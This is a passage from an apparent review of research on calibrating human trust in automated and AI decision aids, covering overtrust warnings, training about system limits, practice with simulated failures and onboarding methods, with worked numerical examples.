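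### Warnings against excessive trust

Researchers have studied trust repair, which raises trust, much more than ways to lower trust in people who trust a system too much. A recent experiment with a chatbot suggests that a simple warning does little to lower it.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continuously compared an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it, five each for tasks in hiring, finance and law. They knew they were using a general-purpose language model, but didn't know that a hidden researcher sometimes inserted flaws into its answers or added corrections and explanations. The sessions produced 144 recorded steps.

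When the trust score exceeded the trustworthiness score by more than a small margin, the screen displayed a fixed warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Users whose trust score was too low saw a message saying that the system generally performed well.

The chatbot's performance got worse on 25 occasions, and on 16 of them the participant's trust score did not change. This was true of people with and without experience in the field. The warning also had almost no observable effect. When it appeared alone, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

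The score itself may explain much of this. The participant's decision to accept or reject the chatbot's answer accounted for about 85% of each new reading and the participant's ratings for only 15%, so the score mostly measured reliance. Someone who became suspicious, checked an answer carefully and then accepted it could get the same score as someone who had ignored the warning. The score also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps when trust and trustworthiness were close enough that the design called for no warning, so it seems to have been slow to change regardless of what was on the screen.

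It is also uncertain whether participants should have changed their minds on those 16 occasions. The hidden researcher judged how serious each flaw was, and the chatbot's trustworthiness score fell accordingly. But one flawed answer is limited evidence about a chatbot's general reliability, and a participant who did not notice the flaw had no new evidence. The timing of the scores also made participants appear to overtrust the chatbot, because its score fell before they had seen the flawed answer and theirs could change only after they had rated it.

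Added corrections and explanations changed the trust score more often than the warning did, but they usually raised it. When one of them accompanied the warning or message, the score changed on 19 of 21 steps, rising on 14 and falling on five. Explanations that added background raised it on seven of ten occasions, including three of the four when the participant already appeared to trust the chatbot too much. Corrections closed the gap on all six occasions of apparent overtrust, because fixing the answer raised the chatbot's own score. The participant's trust also rose on three of those six. Bringing the chatbot closer to the participant's opinion of it is a good result, but it is different from correcting that opinion.

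Ding and colleagues do not claim to show what caused these changes. The hidden researcher chose when and how to intervene, rather than leaving this to chance. Eight of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in the participant's trust, so some of the later rises may have been recoveries that would have happened anyway. Ding and colleagues also based the chatbot's starting score on a general benchmark instead of its performance on these tasks, so in all 15 sessions the participant appeared to trust it too little at the start. The study used 15 people and invented tasks, so its results describe how this testbed behaved and provide little evidence about users in general.

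A simpler reason to expect little from the warning is that it gave participants no error rate and did not identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Most people already know that a chatbot can make mistakes. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who follows the advice has to check 20 answers on average to find one error, and the same warning appears on all of them.

### Whether excessive trust is harder to correct

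Ding and colleagues observe that most remedies for misplaced trust address disuse, and that methods for reducing reliance have developed largely outside research on trust. So there has been no fair comparison between correcting too little trust and correcting too much. Drivers who regained trust had experienced many minutes of good driving, while users who apparently trusted the chatbot too much got two short sentences. A fair experiment would start with one group overestimating the automation and another underestimating it by the same amount, then give both equally informative evidence.

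Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment with false reliability figures comes closest to such a comparison, and in it people corrected an inflated figure sooner than a low one. Trust also fell within seconds when a car swerved, and people bet less after a handful of confident errors. When people can see failures, their trust falls easily, so excessive trust does not seem harder to lower than low trust is to raise, and the main difference is that researchers have studied it less.

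Trust may be harder to keep down, however. Each time a system succeeds, its operator tends to trust it more. This helps an operator who trusts a good system too little and keeps using it, but it pushes one who has just learned that a mostly reliable system has a dangerous weakness back towards trusting it too much. The drivers whose trust returned to its starting level minutes after two swerves may be an example.

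Lowering trust also usually has to be more selective than raising it. An operator who distrusts a good aid can simply follow it more often. One who trusts it too much can usually keep relying on it, because it is usually right, but she needs to doubt it in certain conditions, such as in fog or behind a white lorry. A general warning can't teach her that, and neither can a single failure unless she works out what caused it.

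## Training by explaining the automation's limits

An instructor can tell operators about failures they might not encounter in years of use, and the conditions that cause them. Lee and See say training should cover how different situations change what the automation can do, as well as its expected reliability, how it works and what it is for.

Explaining an aid's limits can change an operator's average trust in it, or it can help her tell its good advice from its bad. For example, an operator might estimate that an aid is right 80% of the time in all weather, when it is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% in fog. General warnings might lower her estimate to 70% in all weather, whereas a lesson about fog might bring her to the correct figure for each condition. A researcher can detect the difference only by measuring her trust or reliance separately in clear weather and in fog.

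### What operators can learn from a description

Telling operators how reliable the automation is overall can correct their estimate of its average reliability, but it gives them no way to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, a study of an aid that helps pilots detect and handle icing, attributes misplaced trust partly to operators knowing only the overall figure.

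Even so, knowing that an aid is fallible can help. Lee and See describe a study by Wickens and colleagues of pilots whose display included partly unreliable predictions about aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were imperfect helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. The pilots could check the predictions against that data, but a chatbot user who reads that the system can make mistakes often has nothing on the screen to check its answers against.

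Lee and See point out that people judge risks differently when they hear frequencies, vivid images or specific instances than when they hear percentages without context, and suggest that presentation could affect trust in a similar way. Describing one terrible accident may therefore change operators' trust more than giving the error rate, but it could lower trust in every situation, including those where the automation works well.

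An operator who knows how a system works can predict limits that nobody has listed. A driver who knows that her car detects the lane from painted lines can expect trouble on a snow-covered road, even if her instructor never mentioned snow. In the dissertation *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor found that showing people an aid's algorithm, whether as text or as a diagram, affected both their reported trust and their performance. But a change in reported trust is not necessarily an improvement, and an operator can follow a diagram without knowing when the aid will fail.

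What operators hear outside a course can also shape their view of the automation. Lee and See recommend that instructors take account of gossip and informal discussion, in both initial training and retraining, so that operators' understanding reflects what the automation can do. They warn that cultural differences in expectations can lead to misuse and disuse unless training addresses them.

### Trust that depends on the situation

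Lee and See credit the idea of resolution to *Trust in decision aids* (1998), in which Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman discuss a model of trust and its implications for training. Cohen, Parasuraman and other colleagues had set out the model with a training strategy in a 1997 report. In this approach, trust is the operator's judgement of how likely the aid is to be right, given what she knows about the present situation.

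The overall figure is an average of these conditional ones:

P(right) = sum over situations of P(situation) × P(right in that situation)

Two aids with the same average accuracy can differ in how accurate they are under particular conditions. If half of all cases occur in fog, an aid that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% in fog, 100% in clear weather and 60% in fog, or 80% in both. If an instructor teaches only the average, the operator has to guess how accurate the aid is in each condition.

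The conditional figures also help an instructor choose which limits to teach. Suppose an operator currently follows the aid in every situation, and can only follow it or use her own answer. Teaching her about one situation improves her overall accuracy by:

share of cases in that situation × (her accuracy there − the aid's accuracy there)

If an operator is right 75% of the time in fog, the aid is right 65% of the time, and half the cases are foggy, learning about the aid's weakness in fog raises her overall accuracy by 0.5 × (75 − 65) = 5 percentage points. If only one case in 50 is foggy, the gain is 0.2 points, though the lesson may still be worthwhile if errors in fog are dangerous. Learning that the aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% at dusk doesn't improve her accuracy, because the aid would still be more accurate than she is.

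That changes if she can check the advice. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches any error, and an error she misses takes ten minutes to repair. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. An operator who knows only the average accuracy of 80% should check every case, while one who knows how fog affects accuracy should check only the foggy cases. The table shows the expected time spent on checks and repairs for 100 cases, half of them in fog.

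| What the operator checks | Time spent checking | Errors missed | Time spent on repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 20 | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Everything | 100 minutes | 0 | 0 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Foggy cases only | 50 minutes | 2.5 | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |

To judge a recommendation, an operator who thinks of trust in this way needs to know what kind of situation she is in and how the aid usually performs there. She should also ask whether the aid has accounted for whatever makes this case unusual, and whether she has time to find out.

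In a 2000 paper, Cohen applied training for trust to the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army program to build an intelligent assistant for a future attack and scout helicopter. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the part of the system that manages cockpit information. It estimates what the crew intends to do, selects pages and symbols for the displays, positions windows, pans and zooms the view, and allocates tasks. A pilot could reasonably trust its choice of symbols and still doubt its estimate of her intentions. Training for such a system therefore has to cover how its trustworthiness varies between functions as well as between situations.

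Lee and See, citing Cohen, say that people trust an aid more appropriately when they can distinguish precisely between situations. As an example, they give a study by Masalonis in which training made trust in air traffic decision aids more appropriate. These aids were more reliable in some situations than in others, so the training probably helped controllers tell those situations apart. A full demonstration would show that trained controllers trusted the aids less than untrained controllers did in situations where the aids were less reliable, but no less where they were more reliable.

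Conditional training also requires the operator to remember the conditions and recognise them in time. Cohen and Parasuraman later co-wrote *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser et al., 2014), which describes how to add visual cues to an interface so that users accurately perceive how trustworthy a system is. Such a cue can help an operator who has forgotten her training, if she notices it and knows what it means.

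### Explanations that make errors easier to excuse

Operators can also come to trust an aid more after hearing about its weaknesses. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues reported experiments in which participants distrusted even reliable aids after watching them make errors. Participants who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more. This happened even when the extra trust was unwarranted, so the explanation did not reliably improve their judgment of when to trust the aid.

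Explaining why an aid makes errors may make them seem like a normal part of how it works, which would help an operator who thinks in all-or-none terms keep using a good aid. But she could understand why the aid makes errors and still not know how often it makes them.

Suppose two operators are each right 75% of the time on their own. One has an aid that is right 90% of the time, and the other has an aid that is right 60% of the time. After seeing some errors, both estimate their aid's accuracy at 70%. An explanation then raises both estimates to 80%.

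| Aid's true accuracy | Score before the explanation | Score after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75%, because she rejects the aid | 90%, because she follows it |
| 60% | 75%, because she rejects the aid | 60%, because she follows it |

The same explanation raises the first operator's performance by 15 points and lowers the second's by the same amount. A researcher who tested only the better aid would conclude that explaining errors improves performance.

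Sometimes an explanation justifies more trust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large fault of constant size, and that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand. Both reactions can be sensible. If a pump always delivers 10% less than its setting, an operator who knows this can set it higher to get the amount she wants. She can't correct for a pump whose output varies unpredictably by a few per cent in either direction.

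An operator can reasonably rely more on an aid if an explanation helps her predict or correct for its errors. For example, knowing that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers may help if she has time to check the picture for shadows. In the earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw each photograph for only three quarters of a second, so an explanation of this kind might make them feel better about the detector's errors without helping them find those errors.

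### Drivers who know what to expect

The experiment with 51 drivers and three descriptions of adaptive cruise control is better evidence that instruction can improve discrimination. From the start, drivers given the correct description cut back on their side task as difficult situations approached, rather than becoming more cautious throughout the drive.

Beggiato and Krems reported in 2013 that trust rose steadily over the three drives among drivers who had read the correct description. It also rose among those who had read about problems that never occurred, but from a lower start. Trust fell and did not recover among drivers whose description had left out the real problems.

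All three groups used the same system on the same route, so differences in its performance can't explain these results. Trust declined among the drivers given the incomplete description, even as their mental models became more accurate. They seem to have reacted partly to the surprise, or to being given a misleading description. An instructor who leaves out a system's weaknesses to encourage people to use it may therefore discourage them once they encounter those weaknesses.

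Drivers tend to forget limits they have read about but not encountered, so an instructor needs either to repeat the rare ones or to teach something that does not depend on remembering them.

### Teaching every limit or teaching responsibility

Instead of giving drivers a long list of limits, training can teach them that they remain responsible for the car at all times. DeGuzman and Donmez compared these two kinds of training for advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022). As the title indicates, they concluded that training need not cover every limitation.

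A good argument for this conclusion is that nobody can list every combination of road, weather and traffic that might make a system fail, and a software update may change which ones do. A driver who watches the road can respond to a failure without knowing its cause. But training her to be equally watchful everywhere doesn't teach her when the system is more likely to fail. If the training works, she relies on the system less in general and loses some of its benefit.

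The two kinds of training can also interfere with each other. Suppose a system has 20 limits, each equally likely to cause the next failure, and a driver remembers eight of them. When she recognises one of those eight, she watches closely enough to catch 95% of failures. The share she catches overall also depends on how closely she watches the rest of the time.

| Driver | Caught when she knows the limit | Caught when she doesn't | Caught overall |
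|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only responsibility, and is moderately watchful everywhere | – | 70% | 70% |
| Learned eight limits, and relaxes elsewhere | 95% | 40% | 62% |
| Learned both, and stays moderately watchful elsewhere | 95% | 70% | 80% |

The driver who learns a list of limits and relaxes in situations not on it has better resolution than the driver who was taught only about responsibility. But she catches fewer failures, because she wrongly assumes the list is complete. In this example, the best course teaches the most important limits and makes clear that there are others. The percentages are invented, and a real comparison would also have to measure how long drivers stay watchful when nothing goes wrong.

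### General lessons about machine learning

AI literacy courses teach how machine learning works in general and do not prepare people for a particular system. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) propose in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that such courses should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. They see calibrating trust as a learning problem, because people who lack an adequate mental model judge an AI by superficial cues or by attitudes they already hold.

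The proposed course teaches the same idea in several forms. Pupils might sort animal cards by visible features, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree, and then write them in code. They begin with an existing set of rules, modify it, and later create their own. They study how a model reaches its decisions before they train one, and afterwards they consider how its errors relate to the data. A pupil who adds a new animal may find that the old rules put it in the wrong group, a simple example of why a model can fail on cases unlike those it was built for.

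Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 machine-learning activities for schools that found few went this far. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, pupils used a model without seeing it, pressed buttons or deployed a finished model. Only two entries in the whole collection involved open-ended creation.

Haritz and colleagues support their course with theories of education and research on trust, but they do not present a trial showing that it makes pupils' trust more accurate. Some of the research they cite suggests that people with more AI literacy tend to trust a system less when they can't see how it works. This caution may be healthy, but lower average trust isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who has learned that models fail on unfamiliar data still has to find out what data a particular model was trained on and recognise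 when a case is unfamiliar to it.

### Telling lay users that an AI is fragile

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested instruction about one AI system. They recruited 418 people in the UK, who each looked at 15 images of skin lesions that the system had assessed for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each image came with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score indicating how closely the image resembled those the AI had learned from, and a coloured map showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI most. For every image, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

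Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no examples, another saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, but learned that rotating, blurring, or changing the brightness of an image could greatly change the AI's answer about the same lesion. The table shows average trust for each group, before adjustment for differences such as how readily people trust AI in general.

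| Introduction | Trust in individual predictions (0–100) | Trust in the whole system after the task (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| One confident and one unconfident | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| One of each, plus the effect of distortions | 73.1 | 75.2 |

People who had learned that the AI was fragile trusted its predictions about six points more than people who had seen no examples. This difference remained after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for people's general readiness to trust AI and several other characteristics. The difference in trust in the whole system was no longer significant after these adjustments.

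This increase resembles what Dzindolet and colleagues found with explanations of errors, but the disclosure may not have caused it, because the group that learned about distortions had also seen two examples. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the disclosure. Trust in individual predictions differed by 1.9 points between these two groups, which was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that telling people about the fragility raised or lowered their trust.

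Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration as the distance between a participant's average rating and each of six benchmarks of the AI's performance. The group that learned about distortions differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. But when a group's ratings rise by six points, they move closer to any benchmark above them and further from any below. Some of these differences could therefore have come from a general rise in trust.

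An average rating also cannot show whether participants rated correct predictions higher than wrong ones. A participant who gave every prediction a 70 could have the same average as one who rated the correct predictions high and the wrong ones low. The experiment did not test whether the introductions improved decisions, because participants did not have to accept or reject any predictions.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people encountered mattered more for trust calibration than the introduction did. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 images, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained another 3%.

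Much of this contrast may come from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70, and the AI is right 70% of the time on one set and 90% on another. The gap between rating and accuracy is then 0 for everyone who saw the first set and 20 for everyone who saw the second, so the set appears to explain all the variation in calibration even though it didn't affect anyone's ratings. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

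Participants had little chance to learn from the cases because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. This probably explains why calibration did not improve over the 15 images. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people got feedback after every answer and learned to correct an AI's misleading confidence within 50 trials. Even without feedback, Ventura and colleagues' participants could have used the reliability score to trust some predictions less than others. The data are published, so other researchers could check whether people who had learned about the distortions used the score better.

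## Training by practising with failures and chosen examples

Drivers who read about a limitation of their car's automation tend to forget it if they never encounter it on the road. Instructors can address this by making sure trainees encounter it. In one afternoon, a simulator can produce several failures that an operator might otherwise wait years to see, and trainees can safely practise noticing them.

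Practice and explanation usually come together, so it is hard to tell what the practice adds. In the second German driving experiment, for example, the participants whose trust held up after a malfunction had both heard about white surfaces and experienced a stop during practice. To separate the two, an experimenter has to warn everyone that the automation can fail but let only some of them experience a failure. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this in a series of experiments.

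### The simulated life-support system

The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within set ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and suggests what to do. The participant sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to work and fixes the fault only if the diagnosis was right.

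Participants could check everything the aid reported, using tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past few minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the experimenters had a record of what each person had looked at. Participants also had to divide their attention between this and two smaller tasks, one of which was writing down a reading every minute.

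For each kind of fault, the experimenters worked out which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis. The checking score was the proportion of these readings that the participant opened before ordering the repair. Someone who needed four readings and opened three scored 0.75. The experimenters treated a low score as complacency.

The experimenters separately counted commission errors, in which a participant follows wrong automated advice. Here, that meant sending the repair order for a fault the spacecraft did not have. Even a complacent participant makes no commission errors while the aid is right, so the experimenters made the aid's last diagnosis in each test wrong.

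### Practice with wrong diagnoses

In the first of these experiments, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some trainees encountered wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that the aid could fail. In the test afterwards, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But as Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) point out in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, they did not look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no fault. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses, but still assumed that nothing was wrong when it reported no fault.

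In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published a full account of one such experiment, which had 24 participants. Practice with failures significantly reduced complacency but did not remove it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test, and that most of these had not checked it properly.

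The experiment provides much stronger evidence about complacency than it could about commission errors. Five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) made commission errors, so with two groups of 12, the difference between groups would have reached the usual threshold for significance only if all five had been in the same group.

### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then reversed the experiment, using practice failures in which the aid stayed silent. They trained engineering students on ten faults over an hour and warned every student to check the system. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults. The students listed the faults they noticed, and an experimenter went through the list with them every 20 minutes so that nobody could overlook a miss.

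The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The experimenters recorded an omission error when a student failed to react to a fault the aid had missed before the system reached an extreme state.

| | Only warned | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
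| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings opened before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The practice made a large difference on the first fault the automation missed, but almost none three faults later. By then, the students who had only heard a warning had experienced a miss during the test, and they seem to have learned as much from it as the others had from the two misses in training. This kind of training may therefore protect operators mainly against the first failure they meet on the job, which is still valuable if a first failure can be fatal.

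Practice with missed alarms did not carry over to how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about the same share of the readings they needed, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, even though the aid had already failed twice within the previous few faults.

The comparison of commission errors is weaker than it looks, because all the students had seen missed alarms by that point, two in one group and four in the other. The checking scores are a cleaner comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before anything had gone wrong in the test. They show no significant difference either. But the experiment had only 23 usable participants, and with about 12 in each group, it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of 30 percentage points in commission errors from practice with misses.

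Another laboratory experiment, with 45 participants, fits the same pattern. During three and a half hours of training on a simulated plant, some participants had a fully reliable aid, some had one that misdiagnosed faults, and some had one that missed them. A week later, every participant faced both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept the wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

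Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as desirable because an operator should be able to trust one function of an aid and doubt another. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found that distrust in one function spread to another function of the same component. The separation is sensible if the two functions fail independently. For example, an aid that sometimes misses a leak may still be excellent at diagnosing the leaks it does detect. However, the separation also means that instructors need to show trainees each important function failing, not just the one that is easiest to simulate.

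### A single wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues later ran two larger experiments with a revised version of the life-support task. The first shows that a warning alone achieves little. Of 56 students, 42 worked with one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they carried out. The experimenters told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses in the test, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

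In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. For half of them, the first diagnosis in the test session was wrong. All of them then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one, at which point the experimenters stopped the simulation. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Commission errors, no earlier failure | Commission errors, one earlier failure |
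|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best evidence in the series that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors, though it rests on only 11 errors. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who met the final failure after five correct diagnoses. Among those who met it after 20, the groups differed by one person. The protection may have worn off by then, or the numbers may have been too small to show it. The students without an earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the reverse of what the researchers expected, which suggests that chance considerably affected the results for individual subgroups.

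The early failure also came during the test session, not in training, so it was more like a failure on the first day of a job than an exercise set by an instructor. An operator might take an exercise less seriously because she knows somebody planned it.

Two years before these results appeared, Manzey co-wrote a more pessimistic review with Raja Parasuraman. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own analysis. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. If "prevent" means "eliminate", the later experiment is consistent with the review's conclusion about automation bias, since two students who had experienced a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall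 from nine errors to two, if real, would be well worth a few minutes of training.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

More checking did not always help, because people could open a reading without absorbing it. In the first of the two larger experiments, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. The students who noticed the error slowed down when a reading did not match the diagnosis.

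For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a questionnaire, which students answered as soon as they had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. It asked what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much lower.
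- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

Students who made an error may misremember the check for the same reason they made the error, so their answers can't show exactly what happened when they looked at the screen. Still, the timing data and the questionnaire both indicate that a sizeable share of commission errors comes from opening readings without paying attention to what they show. A trainee who opens four readings out of habit gets a perfect checking score, and an instructor who looked only at the score would pass her. It would be better to ask her to state what each reading shows before she confirms the diagnosis, and the instructor could include some readings that contradict the aid without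 telling her beforehand.

### Whether practice failures make operators too distrustful

The main objection to this kind of training is that it shows people far more failures than they will meet in real use. In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid missed one practice fault in five. If a real aid misses one in 1,000, a trainee who treats her practice as a fair sample will think it misses faults 200 times as often as it does. She may then stop using it or make needless checks.

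Other findings give the objection some support. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants continued to believe a reliability figure that was too low, and players in the betting game kept placing smaller bets after a burst of confident errors.

The harm from practice depends on how the operator learns. For example, a Bayesian operator who weighs every experience equally might see two failures in ten practice cases.

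| Operator before practice | Expected failure rate before | Expected failure rate after | Failure-free uses needed to return to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, starting from Beta(19, 1) | 5% | 10% | 30 |
| Experienced, starting from Beta(999, 1) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,990 |

Practice doubles the failure rate the newcomer expects, but she soon corrects her estimate. The experienced operator's estimate shifts by only a fifth of a percentage point, but takes almost 2,000 uses to shift back. Refresher training with simulated failures could therefore leave experienced operators with a small but lasting error in their estimates.

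An operator who follows the delta rule at a rate of 0.03 would react more strongly and recover faster. Two failures in a row would lower her estimate from 99.9% to about 94%, and 100 correct answers would bring it back to 99.7%. The false impression hardly matters for her. But if she was checking more only because her estimate had fallen, the extra checking would fade as the estimate recovered, and the benefit of the training would disappear as quickly as the false impression.

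The training can do lasting good only if some of what it teaches survives after the operator's general opinion of the aid recovers. Some evidence suggests that this can happen. Manzey and colleagues followed two of their groups through two hours of work, divided into four blocks. Students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start trusted the aid much less at first. Their trust recovered slowly, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single failure. Their checking did not decline as their trust rose. Over the four blocks they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had met no failure. Despite the extra checking, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to verify a diagnosis.

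These students may have acquired a habit of checking that no longer depended on how much they trusted the aid. But their trust never quite reached the other group's level, so some of the checking could have come from lingering doubt. In the experiment with 45 participants, the three kinds of training left differences in trust that disappeared during the test a week later, which also suggests that practice failures do not lower trust permanently.

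These results don't show whether the practice gave people an inaccurate belief. Manzey and colleagues asked the students to estimate the aid's reliability and to rate their trust in it, but reported only the trust results. A trust rating of 7 out of 10 can't be compared with the aid's record of being right 20 times out of 21.

The checking score has a similar limitation. Its ideal is a full check, however reliable the aid is, so more checking always counts as an improvement. But a person can check too much, since a check is worthwhile only if the aid's errors are frequent or serious enough to justify the time.

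Suppose a full check takes 30 seconds. If the aid is wrong one time in five, checking is worthwhile whenever missing an error would be worse than losing two and a half minutes. If the aid is wrong one time in 1,000, missing an error would have to be worse than losing eight hours and 20 minutes. Someone responsible for the air in a spacecraft should check in either case, but someone whose aid sorts routine correspondence should not. If practice failures taught her to check every letter, the score would still count the course as a success.

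### Keeping the lesson without the false impression

An instructor can't solve the problem by making failures as rare in training as they are in service. Suppose an aid has three functions, each of which can fail in four conditions, and a trainee should meet each of these 12 failures once. At the missed-alarm experiment's pace of ten faults an hour, the course would take six hours if the aid failed on one fault in five, but 1,200 hours if it failed on one in 1,000.

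The instructor can instead tell trainees that she chose the failures, and separately tell them how often the automation fails in actual use. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators without concluding that engines fail every few flights, because they know why the exercise includes the failure. People using an unfamiliar AI aid lack this background knowledge, so they need to be given it. Stating the actual failure rate alongside the practice failures could keep them from misjudging how often the aid fails on average.

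Another option is to end the course with a long run of ordinary cases. For an operator who learns by the delta rule, this would restore the estimate before she starts work. The run would also be the first test of a new habit of checking, so the instructor could see whether the operator kept it up.

Two Berlin experiments have published error counts for practice and no-practice groups, but neither tested the first remedy. Participants heard only that the aid could fail or that its reliability was high but imperfect. A direct test would need three groups that all receive the same warning. The first would see no failures during practice, the second would see failures but not be told the failure rate, and the third would see failures and be told the true rate. If the objection is right, the second group should underestimate the aid's reliability and the third should not.

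### Choosing practice cases for an AI aid

The Berlin researchers knew exactly how their aid could fail because they had programmed the failures, but developers of AI systems based on machine learning often lack this knowledge. Such a system may do badly on kinds of cases that nobody has identified yet, and someone has to find them before a course can cover them. A course that teaches people when to rely on an AI aid before they first use it is called onboarding.

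Hussein Mozannar and his colleagues have developed algorithms that choose the cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag start from a model of the person. Before any training, she has a prior rule for when to rely on the AI, such as "always" or "unless the picture is blurred". After training, she compares each new case with the examples she has studied:

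- If the new case is close enough to a studied example, she does what worked there.
- If it is not close to any of them, she falls back on her prior rule.

Each example therefore governs a region of similar cases around it. The algorithm works from a set of past cases for which the right answer, the AI's answer and an estimate of the person's own performance are available. It looks for the example whose region would add most to the accuracy of the person and the AI together, adds that example to the course, and repeats the search to find the best one to add next. The value of an example is:

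gain = sum over the cases in its region of (chance of being right under the lesson − chance of being right under the prior rule)

By this measure, an example in which the AI fails badly has no value if the person would have ignored the AI anyway. An example can also be valuable because it teaches the person to rely on the AI more.

During the training, the person works through each chosen example, learns whether relying on the AI was right, and tries to draw a general lesson about similar cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), a later paper by Mozannar and other colleagues, automates part of this last step. Its algorithm again looks for regions in which the prior rule loses accuracy. A language model then writes a short description of each region, compares cases inside the region with cases outside it, and revises the description to separate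 them better. Trainees practise on examples from the region with feedback and also receive the resulting rule in plain language.

### A worked example with two regions

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 road photographs for traffic lights, and for each one a person can accept its answer or give her own. Her initial rule is to accept the AI's answer unless the photograph is blurred.

| Kind of photograph | Number | AI is right | Person is right alone | Correct under her prior rule | Correct after a lesson |
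|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 200 | 60% | 80% | 120, following the AI | 160, using her own answer |
| Blurred | 100 | 85% | 65% | 65, using her own answer | 85, following the AI |
| All others | 700 | 90% | 80% | 630, following the AI | 630, no lesson needed |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 815 | 875 |

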